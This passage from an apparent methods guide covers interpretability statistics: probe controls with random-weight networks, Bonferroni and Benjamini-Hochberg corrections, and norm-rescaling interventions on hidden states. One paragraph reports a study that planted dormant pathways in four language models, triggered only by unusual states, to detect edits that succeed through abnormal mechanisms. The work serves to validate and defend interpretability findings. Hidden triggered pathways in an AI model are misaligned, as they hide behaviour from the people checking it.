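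*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises the original control for ignoring context, since it would always label "love" a noun or always label it a verb. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that accuracy on random labels dropped substantially when the probes were applied to a network with random weights. Selectivity therefore depends on the hidden states as well as on the probe. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that low selectivity also doesn't settle whether the network represents the property.

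A further control is to run the whole analysis on networks with random weights. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* turns this into a significance test with B random networks:

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high) / (B + 1)

A comparison with twenty random networks can give a p-value as low as 0.048. In a test with 100, probes for the sentiment of film reviews beat guessing at every layer of BERT, but they did not score significantly higher than probes on the random networks at any layer. In Pythia-160m, the token vectors predicted the coordinates of places with an R² of about 0.45 before any of the model's blocks had run. The random networks in a test of norms should keep the trained token vectors, because the lengths of these vectors can already depend on word frequency.

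Running many tests also makes false positives more likely. Berdnikov and Liokumovich ran 49 tests, correlating the radius with seven variables in seven models. If none of the relations were real, two or three would still be expected to pass p = 0.05. The Bonferroni correction divides 0.05 by the number of tests, which gives a threshold of about 0.001. The correlation with distance in Llama-3.3, which barely passed 0.05, would fail. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) points out that the problem is greater in searches through thousands of sparse-autoencoder features.

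The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure is less strict because it limits the expected share of false results among those a researcher accepts. *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) applies it to groups of neurons. For m p-values in ascending order, the procedure finds the largest k for which

p_k ≤ k α / m

and accepts the first k results. With α = 0.05 and p-values of 0.001, 0.012, 0.021, 0.035 and 0.30, it accepts four, while Bonferroni accepts only the first.

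The procedure's standard guarantee assumes independent tests, but neighbouring layers share most of their hidden state. A researcher can allow for this by repeatedly shuffling the quantity's values among the objects and recording the strongest correlation across all layers, models and variables after each shuffle. The strongest correlation in the unshuffled data should exceed nearly all of these. No correction can account for analyses that a researcher ran but did not report.

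### 7. Change the norm and predict the answer

The last step is an intervention that rescales only the relevant component, to check that the output moves as the proposed code predicts:

h′ = h + (c − 1) P(h − m)

Here m is the chosen origin, P keeps only the part of a vector that lies in the relevant subspace, and c is the scale factor.

Suppose the length of this component is 10 + 2 log₁₀(distance in light years). The component has length 12 for a star 10 light years away and 14 for one 100 light years away. Multiplying the first star's component by 14/12 should change the model's answer from 10 to 100 light years, and shrinking it to length 11 should change the answer to about 3 light years. An edit that moves the state equally far in an unrelated direction should not produce either change. Vardhan and Teja's experiments show that edits matched in size can diverge over several layers.

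Precise predictions like these help show whether an intervention changed an encoded magnitude or damaged the model generally. This distinction mattered for the claim about reasoning effort, because shrinking the states with the largest norms pushed one model's accuracy below chance.

Mehrafarin and Konstas kept the norm fixed and turned the last hidden state of a prompt either towards the average of the states that had produced the right answer or towards the average of those that had not. In Llama 3.1 8B, mean accuracy rose from 46 to 80 per cent in the first case and fell to 9 per cent in the second. They used the correct answers to sort the states, so the model could not have made this improvement by itself. But the result shows that changing a state's direction can raise or lower accuracy without changing its norm.

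A probe's weights are a poor guide to which component to edit. Suppose one entry of the state contains a signal plus noise, and another contains only the same noise. The best probe subtracts the second entry from the first, so its weights are (1, −1), but the signal lies along (1, 0). Mehrafarin and Konstas compared the weights of their probes with the direction in which the states varied with each probe's output. The median cosine across probes was 0.30 in Llama and 0.23 in Qwen. That direction almost matched the difference between the average states of the two classes, with a median cosine of 0.99, so an edit should follow that difference.

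Interventions can also push a state outside its normal range. If the standard deviation of the norms is 8 per cent of their mean, doubling an average norm puts it more than 12 standard deviations above the mean. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) proves for a simple case that replacing single entries can also push a state out of range. For example, the states (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) both lie within a circle of radius 1, but replacing the second entry of the first state with that of the second gives (0.9, 0.9), which has norm 1.27. Keeping the edited norm within the range found among similar objects reduces this risk, but makes effects smaller and harder to detect.

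An edit that produces the expected answer may work through a mechanism the network doesn't normally use. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted pathways in four language models. The pathways stayed inactive on all normal test prompts, but unusual states could activate them. Liu and Chen then made edits meant to change an answer, such as the pronoun after "The king from Paris said that", and switched the pathways off to see which edits had depended on them.

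On the pronoun task, an edited state's distance from the nearest normal state identified edits that worked through a planted pathway with an AUROC of only 0.21 to 0.46, where chance is 0.5. These edits tended to produce states closer to normal. A better check restricted neurons in later layers to their normal ranges and measured how much of the answer's advantage disappeared. Its AUROC was 0.82 to 1.00 when the planted activity was outside those ranges, but only 0.39 to 0.70 in the three larger models when every neuron stayed within its range.

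In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8 per cent of successful edits depended on abnormal activity in single neurons. In Qwen2.5-7B, about 30 per cent did for one type of edit on subject-verb agreement. Liu and Chen trained the direction of this edit but excluded the directions that normally carry the information. Training an edit to succeed can therefore make it work through an abnormal pathway. A rescaling that the researcher fixes in advance avoids that particular risk.

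A network may use the norm even if editing the norm doesn't change its output. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes a network that copies its input to two places and outputs 1 if either copy is 1. Setting one copy to 0 never changes the output, because the other copy is enough to produce it. Similarly, a network could store distance in both the norm and the direction, so changing only the norm might not change its answer. To test for this, a researcher would have to change each separately and then both together.
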